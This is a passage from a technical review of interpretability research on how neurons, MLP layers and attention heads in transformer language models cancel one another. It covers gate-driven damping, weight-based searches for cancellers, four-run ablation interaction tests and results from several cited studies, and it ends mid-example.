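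Gurnee and colleagues set each neuron's activation to a range of fixed values. Higher values of neuron 945 increased s and made the model less certain, while higher values of neuron 2882 decreased s and made it more certain. Adding a vector can shorten the stream only if the rest of the stream partly points the other way, so neuron 2882 must have been offsetting part of the stream. The experiments changed one neuron at a time, so they don't establish that this part came from neuron 945.

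To cancel each other, neurons 945 and 2882 would have to be active on the same tokens. If each were active at 1% of positions, independently of the other, neuron 2882 would be active at only 1% of the positions where neuron 945 is. The signs of both activations matter too, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan stress that a nearly closed gate reverses the sign of what a neuron writes.

#### Matching what neurons read and write

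Comparing read weights with write vectors gives a clue about causation by showing which neurons could respond to the target. Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared every neuron's write vector with every neuron's read weights in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J. Most layers' outputs aligned best with what the same layer reads, not with what the next few layers read, as Kearney had expected. This happened because many neurons had write vectors parallel or opposite to their own read weights. Kearney called the parallel ones "preserve neurons" and the opposite ones "erasure neurons".

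Kearney then ran a few erasure neurons from layer 1 of GPT-2 on a collection of English texts. With the erasure neuron in place, the MLP's total output along the neuron's read direction was only somewhat correlated with what was already there, but the correlation became much stronger when Kearney removed the neuron. This suggests that the rest of the MLP was reinforcing the direction and that one neuron was offsetting much of that reinforcement. Kearney picked these examples from a layer where such neurons seemed most common, so we can't tell from them how often single neurons have this much influence.

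The same comparison can produce a list of possible cancellers for a target neuron by finding neurons in later layers that read from the direction the target writes in and write in the opposite direction. The list does not show whether much of their input comes from the target.

Such neurons occur in different layers depending on the kind of MLP. Gerstner and Schütze classified the neurons of twelve gated models, using a cosine of −0.5 as the threshold for opposed read and write weights. They found depletion neurons mostly in the last few layers. In GPT-2, which has no gates, Gurnee and colleagues found strongly opposed weights mainly in the first quarter of the network, among neurons that were active very often. Their cosines rarely went below about −0.8, so even these neurons wrote something besides the negative of what they read.

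A neuron's weights can suggest the wrong sign for its effect. In one of Gerstner and Schütze's examples, neuron 9634 in layer 31 of OLMo-7B looks like a depletion neuron for "again". On some text where "again" is a plausible next word, for instance after "once", its gate is slightly negative and its other input is positive. Their product is negative, so the neuron promotes "again". A search based only on weights would list it as a canceller for a target that promotes "again", although it helps the target in these contexts. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a more general reason for caution, which is that a neuron can contribute to several features, depending on the context.

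#### Neurons that promote and suppress the same words

A neuron can also oppose the target's effect on a word without having a strongly opposed write vector. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's write vector by the unembedding to estimate the neuron's effect on every token in the vocabulary. Most neurons slightly affect many tokens, but some strongly affect a small set of related tokens, such as numbers that could be years. These neurons have high kurtosis, which means that a few of their values are extreme. Skew shows whether the extremes are mostly positive, as in prediction neurons, or mostly negative, as in suppression neurons.

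Prediction neurons became more common after the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. This pattern held in five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different starting points, and broadly in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Many prediction and suppression neurons affect the same set of tokens, and the suppression neurons are far more active when the next token does belong to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues propose an ensemble hypothesis to explain this, in which each neuron gives an imperfect estimate of whether, say, a year comes next, and the model combines many estimates whose errors are partly independent. The suppression neurons would then keep the combined estimate from being too confident.

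If this is right, looking for the canceller of a single prediction neuron could be misleading. Suppose five neurons promote years and three suppress them, and all eight are active before a date. A search based on the logits of years would find the same three cancellers for each of the five targets. These would be real offsets, but not evidence of a special connection between any two neurons. Searching for the cancellers of several similar targets at once would reveal the overlap.

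### Counterweights to a named neuron

Ahmad and colleagues come closest to listing the cancellers of particular MLP neurons. They gave four models true and false versions of factual statements that differed only in the attribute asserted, and kept the pairs that each model judged correctly. They then measured the difference in logits between words for the right verdict and words for the wrong one. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect, and these were the targets.

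Ahmad and colleagues used the weights to find candidates, choosing components that had a word for truth or falsity, in any language, among the tokens they most promoted or suppressed. They then weakened the target's signal and remeasured each candidate's effect on the verdict. Of the 81 candidates that the targets could influence, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, whose support for the correct verdict fell along with the target's signal. The other 13 didn't pass the statistical test. The candidates included attention channels and combinations of weights as well as MLP neurons, so the 52 counterweights are not all neurons.

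The study features one counterweight in each model:

| Model | Target neurons (layer.neuron) | Counterweight | Targets' effect on verdict | Counterweight's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 18.11065 | 23.8972 | +4.1 | −0.10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28.2046 and 33.4294 | 38.7088 | +5.1 | −2.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.13149 and 24.14758 | 27.13033 | +10.3 | −5.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.14286 and 19.8228 | 31.8773 | +6.6 | −1.5 |

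Each effect is how much the margin for the correct verdict falls when the activations take their values from the opposite statement, summed over the true and false versions. The targets' effects already include the response of later components, so dividing one column by the other doesn't give the exact share of the effect that the counterweight offsets. The cases still differ widely, with the counterweight's opposition at about 2% of the target's effect in Llama and about 55% in Qwen.

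The count of 52 doesn't measure how common cancellers are, because Ahmad and colleagues chose candidates that were visibly connected to words about truth. A neuron that offset the target's write vector without affecting those words might have been left out. The contexts also all involve judgements of true and false. Scoring neuron 8972 against neuron 11065 on ordinary text, along 11065's write vector, would show whether the two Llama neurons are related outside such judgements.

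## Telling a specific canceller from an MLP's general opposition

A neuron can reach the top of the ranking only because its MLP's output opposes most of what the MLP reads. Studies of whole layers have measured the size of this general opposition, and a claim about a specific pair of neurons needs evidence of an effect beyond it.

### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

When Patrawala and colleagues first reported the opposition between neighbouring layers, at NeurIPS in 2025, they suggested that its purpose is what they call propose-and-reject. A layer writes several candidate features, and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for instance, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the first two. If this is right, a neuron in the next layer that opposes the target could be rejecting what the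 target wrote. Patrawala and colleagues say they don't test this hypothesis explicitly, but the opposition looked selective in two of their experiments.

One experiment scaled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition grew roughly linearly with the contribution. When the contribution was removed, the next layer tended to write in the contribution's direction instead. So the next layer responds to the contribution, and a shared upstream cause can't explain all of the opposition.

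The other experiment approximated the next layer's response to small changes by a matrix. The eigenvectors of the symmetrized matrix are directions that the layer opposes or reinforces, and the eigenvalues measure how strongly. At −1, the layer removes everything added along that direction. Patrawala and colleagues took the fifty eigenvectors that carried most of the previous layer's contribution and found that their eigenvalues clustered near −1 and +0.5. The layer seemed to erase some parts of the contribution and strengthen others, rather than reduce it uniformly.

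Neither experiment compared the previous layer's contribution with other vectors that the next layer could have read. Dam and Gopalakrishnan made that comparison in October 2026 and found that the next layer opposes other vectors about as much. They also ran the released code on Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the earlier paper. The average cosine was −0.123 across the layers where the effect is supposed to occur, and −0.212 for the strongest pair. The published figure of about −0.2 is closer to the value for the strongest pair than to the average.

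### Attention, co-writing and damping

Dam and Gopalakrishnan start by separating what a layer writes because of the previous layer's contribution from what it would have written anyway. Let v be that contribution and v̂ the vector of length 1 in the same direction. The next layer adds an attention output a and an MLP output m(x), where x is the stream that the MLP reads, with v in it. How far the layer writes along v, in units of v's length, is

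(v̂ · a) / |v| + (v̂ · m(x)) / |v|

Now run the same MLP on x − v, which is the same input without the previous layer's contribution. Adding and subtracting the result splits the second term in two:

A = (v̂ · a) / |v|

C = (v̂ · m(x − v)) / |v|

D = (v̂ · [m(x − v) − m(x)]) / |v|

layer's output along v = A + C − D

A is the attention part. C, the co-writing, is what the MLP writes along v when v is absent. D, the damping, is how much less it writes along v when v is present. The equation holds by definition for any layer, so only the sizes of the three terms are informative. The two layers cancel when D is greater than A + C, and the next layer's offset share on the previous one is D − A − C.

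The table gives averages over neighbouring layers, from about an eighth to five eighths of the way through each model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan first removed a few dimensions with extreme values and the part of each contribution that all tokens share, because these can otherwise determine the sign.

| Model | MLP | Attention A | Co-writing C | Damping D | A + C − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | gated | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
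| Qwen2.5-0.5B | gated | −0.060 | 0.208 | 0.336 | −0.189 |
| Mistral-7B | gated | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | gated | 0.005 | 0.190 | 0.118 | +0.076 |
| Pythia-160m | no gate | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 | no gate | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP would write 0.275 along the previous contribution if that contribution were missing. When it is present, the MLP writes 0.497 less, which comes to −0.222, and attention brings the total to −0.244. The net opposition is therefore only about half the size of the MLP's response to the contribution.

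The split also explains the scaling experiment. When the contribution is scaled to zero, there is nothing to damp, so only attention and co-writing remain, and their sum is positive. As the contribution grows, damping grows almost in proportion, and the total falls almost linearly. An MLP that damped every direction equally would produce the same result.

Damping also explains how the opposition arises during training. Across the published checkpoints of OLMo-1B, co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175 while damping rose from 0.004 to 0.304. Neighbouring layers began to cancel once damping exceeded the other two terms.

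Patrawala and colleagues also interpreted the fact that layers oppose mainly their immediate predecessor as a sign of selectivity. But in the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan examined, an MLP damps a contribution from two layers back 90% to 95% as much per unit as one from the layer just before it. The net opposition to the earlier contribution is weaker because the layer in between has already removed part of it, and attention adds more in the same direction.

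### How a closed gate subtracts

A gated neuron's activation is Swish(g · z) × (r · z), where z is the normalised stream, g holds the gate weights and r holds the other read weights. Suppose a neuron writes along the direction it reads. For simplicity, let r and the neuron's write vector w both equal the unit vector e, and let z contain one unit of e, so that r · z = 1.

The gate applies Swish(t) = t / (1 + exp(−t)) to g · z. If g · z = 2, the gate is open. Swish(2) is 1.76, so the neuron adds 1.76e and strengthens the direction it read. If g · z = −1, the gate is closed. Swish(−1) is −1 / 3.718, or −0.27, so the activation is −0.27 × 1 and the neuron adds −0.27e, which subtracts about a quarter of what it read.

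If the stream instead contains −1 unit of e and the gate is still at −1, the activation is −0.27 × −1 = +0.27. The neuron adds 0.27e, which again moves the stream's value along e towards zero. A closed gate therefore shrinks this value whether it is positive or negative. The effect is limited because Swish never goes below −0.278, and both Swish and GELU approach zero again for very negative inputs. A ReLU gate doesn't have this effect because it outputs exactly zero when closed.

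One neuron like this affects only the directions that overlap with its own weights. To see what thousands do together, add a small amount ε of a random direction q to the MLP's input. Leaving out the normalisation, and holding the gate fixed, the neuron's output along q changes by

ε × φ(g · z) × (r · q) × (w · q)

where φ is Swish or GELU. Averaged over all directions in a stream with d dimensions, (r · q)(w · q) equals (r · w) / d. The average change per unit added is therefore

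φ(g · z) × (r · w) / d

This is negative when the gate is closed and r · w is positive. With 1,000 dimensions and 4,000 closed neurons, each with φ = −0.1 and r · w = 1, the sum is −0.4. The MLP would remove 40% of an average direction, although each neuron contributes only −0.0001 to the sum. The new vector can also change the gate, which adds a second term, but this term is smaller than the closed neurons' contribution in all ten gated models.

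Dam and Gopalakrishnan call a neuron "strengthening" if r · w is positive (after adjusting for fixed weights in the normalisation) and "weakening" if it is negative. In the layers they measured, 53% to 91% of neurons were strengthening, and 62% to 83% of gates were closed at a given token. A random direction was damped, on average, by 15% to 46% of its size.

To find which neurons damp the previous layer's contribution, they sorted neurons by type and by whether the gate was open, and calculated each group's part of D:

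| Group of neurons | Llama-3.2-1B | TinyLlama-1.1B | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthening, gate closed | 0.531 | 0.203 | 0.227 |
| Strengthening, gate open | −0.045 | −0.069 | −0.012 |
| Weakening, gate open | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.115 |
| Weakening, gate closed | −0.004 | −0.003 | −0.012 |
| Total damping | 0.497 | 0.145 | 0.318 |

In the ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons account for between 71% (OLMo-1B) and 140% (TinyLlama) of the total. The figure can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons contribute in the opposite direction.

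### Enrichment and depletion neurons

The sign reversal in a single neuron comes from Gerstner and Schütze, who classify neurons by the cosines of the write vector with the linear read weights and with the gate weights. If the cosine with the linear read weights is above 0.5, the neuron is an enrichment neuron, and with an open gate it adds more of what it read. If that cosine is below −0.5, it is a depletion neuron, and with an open gate it removes some of what it read. Either kind is "conditional" if the gate weights are roughly at right angles to the write vector, because something other than the write direction then determines whether the neuron acts on that direction.

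One example is neuron 9766 in layer 28 of OLMo-7B, a conditional enrichment neuron for the word "well". It was most active after "Oh" in a text that continued with "Oh, well". There, both sets of read weights detected that "well" was likely, and the neuron promoted the word further. With a slightly negative gate, the same neuron would remove some of any "well" signal it read.

Conditional enrichment neurons are very common. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons write in a direction similar to one they read, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. Over 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. All twelve models in the study had many of them in their early and middle layers. This range overlaps with the one where Patrawala and colleagues found neighbouring layers opposing each other.

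This is a problem when searching a gated model's weights for neurons with opposed read and write directions. The search would miss most of the neurons responsible for damping, because their weights suggest they would reinforce the target. It would return weakening neurons, which do little of the damping in most of these models. That may help when looking for a specific canceller, but the results would not explain why an average MLP opposes the target. Recording each candidate's gate alongside its weights helps to distinguish a specific canceller from the MLP's general opposition.

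The gate also roughly indicates how much a single neuron could offset. A closed SiLU gate passes at most 0.278 of the signal from the neuron's other read weights, while an open gate can multiply that signal by more than 1. A neuron that removes a large part of the target on its own is therefore more likely to have an open gate. But long weight vectors can make up for a small gate value, so a closed gate doesn't rule out a candidate.

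### Comparing the previous layer with other tokens

Dam and Gopalakrishnan tested whether an MLP damps the previous layer's contribution more than other vectors, measuring the damping of each at the same token. For Llama 3.1 8B, the damping was 0.263 along the actual contribution, 0.289 along the same layer's contribution at another token of the document, 0.296 along its contribution in another document, and 0.255 along a random direction.

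The other gated models gave similar results. The MLP damped the token's own contribution between 88% and 99% as much as a contribution from another token. It damped the token's own contribution and a random direction to within 9% of each other in nine models, but in Phi-3-mini it damped the token's own contribution 20% more. The token's own contribution doesn't stand out, although it should if the next layer were rejecting features that didn't fit the current token.

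The eigenvalue experiment needed the same comparison. Using the text and selection rule from the earlier study, Dam and Gopalakrishnan again took the fifty eigenvectors with the largest share of each vector:

| Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 | Layer's response along the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's contribution | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Same layer's contribution at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
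| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The cluster of strongly negative eigenvalues is at least as large for a contribution that the next layer never received at this token. The only clear difference is that more of the actual contribution's main directions have positive eigenvalues. This could mean that the next layer preserves some of what belongs at this token, but it is not evidence that the layer rejects the actual contribution more strongly.

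Patrawala and colleagues' choice of examples probably also made the pattern clearer. They compared places where the layers opposed each other with places where the cosine was close to zero. Selecting by cosine also selects places where the next layer strongly shrinks its input. Where the cosine was near zero, the next layer's response was weak for all three vectors, between −0.125 and −0.131.

These results remove most of the evidence for propose-and-reject but don't disprove it. A whole layer's contribution mixes many features, and the next layer could cancel a few of them while responding to the total much as it would to any other vector. Testing that would require separating the features first.

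### Removing the negative side of the gate

According to the measurements, damping comes from closed gates, and a training experiment confirms that the cancellation depends on them. Setting closed gates to zero after training is too crude an intervention, because it removed nearly all the damping in the ten gated models but also ruined their predictions.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on a further 249 million tokens and gradually reduced the negative part of the gate function to zero over the first half of the run. They trained another copy in the same way but kept its original gate function. In the altered model, damping fell from 0.336 to −0.002, and the average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. In the unaltered copy, the cosine ended at −0.170. Three runs with different orders of the training data agreed closely.

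Co-writing also fell in the altered model, from 0.208 to 0.082. A drop in co-writing makes the total more negative, so it can't be why the cancellation disappeared. Attention's part barely changed, so the loss of damping must be the reason.

The altered model's loss was 0.165 nats higher than the copy's, so it gave the correct next token about 15% less probability on average (geometric mean). The gap was still narrowing when retraining ended, so part of it may come from the disruption of retraining rather than a lasting need for the negative side. Llama-3.2-1B went from −0.222 to +0.148 in a single run, with a loss penalty of 0.341 nats.

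Smaller models, with 51 million parameters, were trained from scratch without negative gate values. They still had 32% of the usual damping, which came from their weakening neurons. None of these models trained for long enough to develop cancellation between layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether a large model without negative gate values would eventually develop cancellation through another mechanism.

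### Models without gates

In a plain MLP, the activation is φ(r · z), and adding a small amount of a random direction changes it in proportion to the slope of φ. The average response per unit added is

φ′(r · z) × (r · w) / d

The slope φ′ replaces the gate's value in the earlier expression. For GELU, the slope is positive wherever r · z is above about −0.75, and it never falls below −0.13 elsewhere. An active neuron therefore damps a direction when r · w is negative, as in Kearney's erasure neurons.

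In Pythia-160m, the median cosine between a neuron's read weights and its write vector was −0.36 in the measured layers. The model damped the previous layer's contribution by 0.361, about as much as the gated models that cancel. GPT-2's neurons were less opposed, with a median cosine of about −0.10, and the model damped the previous layer's contribution by 0.141. Attention and co-writing together added 0.319, so neighbouring layers in GPT-2 reinforce each other overall. This is why Patrawala and colleagues saw no cancellation there. OPT-1.3B, which uses ReLU, showed no damping of the previous layer's contribution.

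A model can therefore have general opposition even when the cosine between layers is positive. Anyone studying a target neuron in GPT-2 still has to account for the MLP writing less along most directions when those directions are present. The neurons responsible have opposed weights in GPT-2, so a weight search will find them there, but it would mostly miss them in Llama.

### Controls for a claim about one pair

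The same split works for a target neuron and a candidate in a later layer. Let A be the target's contribution, b the candidate's activation in an ordinary run, and b₀ its activation after subtracting A from the candidate's input, with everything else left unchanged. If w is the candidate's write vector, then

offset share = −b₀ (w · A) / (A · A) − (b − b₀) (w · A) / (A · A)

The offset share has two parts: what the candidate would offset without reading the target, and its response to the target. Suppose the share is 0.20, and subtracting A lowers the candidate's activation from 2.0 to 1.5. The candidate would offset 0.15 without reading the target, and only 0.05 depends on the target. Both parts are cancellation in the ordinary run, but only the 0.05 can support a claim that the candidate detects and removes what the target wrote. Three controls help to show whether that response is specific.

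The **random-direction control** replaces A in the input with a random vector of the same length and measures how far the model writes against that vector. It is most useful for the whole MLP. If the MLP damps the target's contribution by 0.30 and random vectors by 0.28, a specific canceller has hardly any extra opposition to explain. A single candidate neuron passes this test too easily. The neuron's response along a random direction is a product of two cosines, each typically around 1/√d, so almost any neuron that reads the target at all will respond more strongly along the target's direction.

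Even for the whole MLP, a result above the random-direction baseline doesn't show that the effect is specific to the target. Contributions from other tokens also exceeded that baseline, by 4% to 22% in the gated models, because layers tend to write in directions that MLPs read. Damping would also vary by only about 0.01 between random vectors, given 2,048 dimensions and a spread of response strengths like those in these models, so even a small difference from the baseline can be statistically significant.

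One control replaces the target's contribution with its contribution at another token. This was informative for layers because a layer writes in a different direction at each token. A neuron has only one write vector, so the replacement changes the contribution's size and perhaps its sign, but not the line it lies along. For a single neuron, the control tests whether the context matters. It inserts a typical contribution from the target at tokens where the target is normally inactive, to check whether the candidate opposes it there too.

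If the candidate removes the same fraction everywhere, it has a fixed response to that direction. If it responds only in contexts where the target is usually active, something else in those contexts must be controlling it, such as a gate that opens when a certain kind of word is expected. The second result would fit propose-and-reject better, but it would also occur if the candidate's gate were closed at the other tokens for unrelated reasons. Those tokens should therefore include some where the candidate is active.

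**Matched neurons.** The best replacement for the layer comparison is to use other neurons' contributions. They should come from the target's layer and have similar sizes, but they should also affect the candidate's activation by a similar amount. A score from Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, is suitable for this matching:

relevance = (r · w_A)² × variance of (a / s)

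Here r holds the candidate's read weights, w_A is the target's write vector, a is the target's activation, and s is the size of the stream, which the candidate's layer divides out. An inner product of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 give a relevance of 0.09, as do an inner product of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Squaring removes the sign of the inner product, so the matching should check the sign separately. For a gated candidate, it makes sense to score the gate weights and the linear read weights separately.

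Suppose the candidate's response offsets 0.08 of the target's output. If it also offsets about 0.07 of the output of most matched neurons, it opposes whatever reaches it, not the target in particular. If it offsets less than 0.01 for nearly all of them, the claim that it specifically cancels the target is much stronger. If the exceptions are neurons that write in almost the same direction as the target, the candidate is specific to that direction but not to the target.

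The candidate also needs to be compared with neurons in its own layer that have similar activity, gate values and alignment between what they read and write. Since the candidate came first in a search over thousands of neurons, comparing it with randomly chosen matches would favour it. A fairer test would be to repeat the whole search for each matched target and compare the best canceller found with the original candidate, using new texts for all of them.

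### What general damping leaves open

Dam and Gopalakrishnan calculated the MLP's full response at a sample of tokens and split it into eigenvectors. In each gated model, the MLP damped at least 5% of these directions by 0.77 or more and amplified between a fifth and two fifths of them. A target that writes along one of the strongly damped directions could lose most of its effect in the next layer, even if the model's average damping is modest.

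Strong damping of the target's direction doesn't show how many neurons cancel it. If 6,000 neurons share a total offset of 0.6 equally, each removes 0.0001 of the target, and there is no single canceller to find. If one neuron supplies 0.3 of the 0.6, general damping is a poor explanation for that neuron. Sorting the layer's neurons by their share of the offset would distinguish these cases, and doing this for a named target would give better evidence about a specific pair than any of the layer averages.

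Some evidence suggests that connections between neurons are concentrated. For a given neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept only the most relevant inputs from earlier neurons and attention channels and replaced the rest with averages. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, small subsets of inputs were enough to closely preserve neurons' activations. When they did this in every layer at once, the models predicted about as well as before if the reduction was moderate. For most pairs of neurons, what one wrote barely overlapped with what the other read, and the dependence was stronger between nearby layers.

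A neuron can depend mainly on a few earlier components while its MLP damps nearly everything. But the relevance score counts reinforcing and opposing connections alike and doesn't involve the later neuron's write vector. It can therefore identify which neurons a candidate responds to, but not whether the candidate writes against them, which has to be measured separately.

Damping also can't explain opposition between two neurons in the same layer, because neither reads the other's output, as *Perturbation Probing* (2026) also notes for gated MLPs. A same-layer canceller would therefore write its whole offset even without the other neuron's output. The random-direction control isn't useful for such pairs, but the matched neurons still are, because two neurons can oppose each other merely because both are active on the same common tokens.

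## Removing the target, the canceller and both

A candidate that passes these controls opposes the target neuron's output specifically. A researcher has to remove the two neurons separately and together to find out how much this opposition affects the model's output and whether it keeps an ordinary ablation from revealing the target's effect.

The test takes four runs of the model on the same text: an unmodified run, one without the target, one without the canceller, and one without either. Removing a neuron here means setting its activation to zero, although other replacement values can change the result. In each of the last three runs, the researcher records how far a logit (or the difference between two logits) has moved from its value in the unmodified run. Then

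interaction = change with both removed − change with target removed − change with canceller removed

Grouping the terms differently gives an equivalent definition:

interaction = effect of removing the canceller once the target is gone − effect of removing it while the target is present

An interaction of zero therefore means that removing either neuron has the same effect whether or not the other is there. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2025) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign to group neurons within an MLP. It applies a linear score to the output immediately after the layer. At that point the contributions of two neurons in the same layer add, so their exact interaction is zero, whatever effects they have later in the model. The four-run test has to use the model's final logits to detect an interaction between them.

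### When a canceller hides the target

Suppose the target adds 2.0 to a logit, the canceller subtracts 1.5, and the normalisation and all other components stay fixed.

| Arrangement | Target removed | Canceller removed | Both removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same layer | −2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Canceller reads the target | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Shared upstream cause | −2.0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

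When the target and the canceller are in the same layer, neither receives the other's output, so the changes from removing each one add together. Removing only the target therefore shows its full effect of 2.0 despite the canceller, but removing both makes the pair look unimportant because their effects cancel.

In the second row, the canceller is downstream and writes −0.75 times what it reads from the target. Removing the target therefore also removes the canceller's −1.5, so the logit falls by only 0.5 and three quarters of the target's effect is hidden. Removing the canceller first raises the logit by 1.5, and removing the target then lowers it by the full 2.0.

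Many real cancellers will probably fall between these cases. If only 0.6 of the canceller's 1.5 is a response to the target, removing the target lowers the logit by 1.4 and the interaction is −0.6. With everything else fixed, the size of the interaction is the part of the canceller's effect that depends on the target. An interaction of zero doesn't rule out cancellation, because the rise of 1.5 when the second neuron is removed shows that this neuron lowers the logit.

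### Testing for a shared upstream cause

The third row has the same numbers as the first. In the earlier example, two neurons read the same name-copying attention head and neither reads the other, so the four runs can't show that the head drives both.

Removing the head can show whether the two neurons share a cause. If the head is the only cause of both activations, both neurons become inactive and the logit loses their combined contribution of 0.5. If the neurons had separate causes, only one would become inactive.

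A further run tests whether the canceller responds to the target or whether the head drives both. With the head still removed, the researcher restores the target's normal activation. If the canceller depends only on the head, it stays inactive and the logit rises by 2.0. If it depends only on the target, it becomes active again and the logit rises by 0.5. A rise between these values suggests that it depends on both. The researcher should measure the rise from the run without the head, because the head may also affect the logit in other ways.

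### Writers and cancellers among attention heads

The closest published design is in Wang's study of three Pythia models. Wang calls the attention heads that support the correct label "writers" and those that oppose it "cancellers". The study used two families of rules for labelling pairs of numbers. The "hierarchical" rules were comparisons, such as whether the sum exceeds 7, and the "modular" rules depended on whether the sum is divisible by a certain number.

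With the roles fixed, Wang removed whole groups of heads on the 500 held-out prompts and measured the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, which equals the difference between their logits. The table gives the changes in this difference when Wang set the heads' outputs to zero, and the interactions calculated from those changes. The last column gives the interaction when Wang replaced the heads' outputs with their averages instead.

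| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Interaction (zero) | Interaction (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | −0.03 | −0.17 |
| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | +0.04 | −0.09 |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | +0.08 | −0.05 |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
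| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

Removing the cancellers raised the preference for the correct label by 0.13 to 0.29 in every setting, and removing the writers lowered it by 0.25 to 0.99. In the first row, the two groups cancel almost exactly, so removing all 14 heads together would have produced no average change.

The joint effects are nearly additive when the outputs are set to zero, so most of the cancellers' opposition doesn't seem to depend on the writers. Of the 27 cancellers, 23 have a writer in an earlier layer, so layer order doesn't explain this. A shared cause is more plausible, since both groups attend to the labels in the examples. When Wang shuffled the content that the strongest canceller in each setting read, its direct opposition fell by 52% to 83%.

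However, each interaction is an average over prompts and a sum over many pairs of heads, so larger interactions with opposite signs could cancel out. The average-replacement results are also less additive, with negative interactions in five of the six settings.

Removing the cancellers also raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points, from starting values between 54.6% and 60.8%. This is weaker evidence than the change in logits, because on the modular rules accuracy also rose when Wang replaced the writers' outputs with averages, even though the writers support the correct label. That rise was 4.0 to 8.8 points, larger than when Wang did the same to the cancellers. Accuracy depends only on which label ranks first, so many small improvements can outweigh a few large losses. Wang did not test a matched group of random heads, which would have shown how much accuracy changes after any comparable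 disturbance.

### A downstream canceller in GPT-2 small

*Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) found a much larger interaction in GPT-2 small. In prompts such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave a book to", three attention heads write evidence for "Bob". Two others, called negative name movers, suppress names that earlier heads have begun to copy. Erramilli replaced heads' outputs with their averages and measured the logit of "Bob" minus the logit of "Alice", across eight kinds of prompt and 128 pairs of names.

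Removing the three writers lowered this margin by only 0.304. Removing the two negative heads raised it by 2.270, and removing all five raised it by 0.136. The interaction is therefore

0.136 − (−0.304) − 2.270 = −1.830

With the negative heads present, the writers seem to contribute about 0.3. When those heads are removed, removing the writers as well causes a further drop of 2.134, about seven times as much. A downstream canceller should produce this pattern. The interaction was also large, at −1.681, when Erramilli set the outputs to zero.

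A negative interaction isn't enough to identify a canceller, because redundancy also produces one. GPT-2 small has eight backup heads for this task. On one kind of prompt, removing the writers lowered the margin by 0.463 and removing the backups lowered it by 0.350, but removing both lowered it by 1.869. The interaction is about −1.06, even though both groups support the answer. Removing a canceller on its own raises the logit, which distinguishes it from a backup.

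Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, tested the same task using values from other prompts as replacements. Removing one of the negative heads, head 7 in layer 10, raised the margin by 1.25. After they had removed the writers, removing this head lowered the margin by 0.27. When they had instead removed an earlier head in layer 8, removing head 7 raised the margin by only 0.62, so its opposition also depends on that earlier head. A canceller can therefore depend on something further upstream as well as on its targets, and measuring only its interaction with a target won't show both.

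### Pairs of MLP neurons

Comparable tests on individual neurons are rare. *Perturbation Probing* took the fifteen neurons with the highest importance scores for one behaviour in each of four models and removed each of the 105 possible pairs in turn. It divided the size of each interaction by the size of the change from removing both neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio was 0.064 for neurons in the same layer and 0.259 for neurons in different layers. In Qwen3-4B, the ratios were 0.020 and 0.026. In the other two models, the effects of single neurons were too small to measure.

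The difference in Llama fits the idea that neurons interact mainly when one can affect the other's input. But the paper attributes it to the attention blocks between the MLPs, not to neurons reading each other's output directly. The pairs also were not selected for opposing each other, so the values give a background level but don't test for cancellation.

The ratio is a poor choice for cancelling pairs because it divides by their joint change, which is small by definition. In the downstream example it would be 1.5 / 0.5 = 3, and the small denominator would also amplify measurement noise. It is better to report the interaction in logits, next to the three changes.

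The effects of removing neurons can also be strongly non-additive when the group contains no canceller. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes six neurons in six layers of Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one does almost no damage, but removing several disrupts the prediction. A test on two of these neurons could easily give a negative interaction, although both promote the same words.

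### How later layers create interactions

Two neurons in the same layer have zero interaction if later components are held fixed. In an ordinary ablation, later components recompute, and the threshold of a later neuron that receives both contributions can be enough to create an interaction.

Suppose that, along the direction a later ReLU neuron reads, the target adds 2.0, its same-layer canceller subtracts 1.5, and the rest of the stream subtracts 1.0. The later neuron adds its activation to the logit.

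| Run | Later neuron's input | Its activation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | −0.5 | 0 |
| Target removed | −2.5 | 0 |
| Canceller removed | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both removed | −1.0 | 0 |

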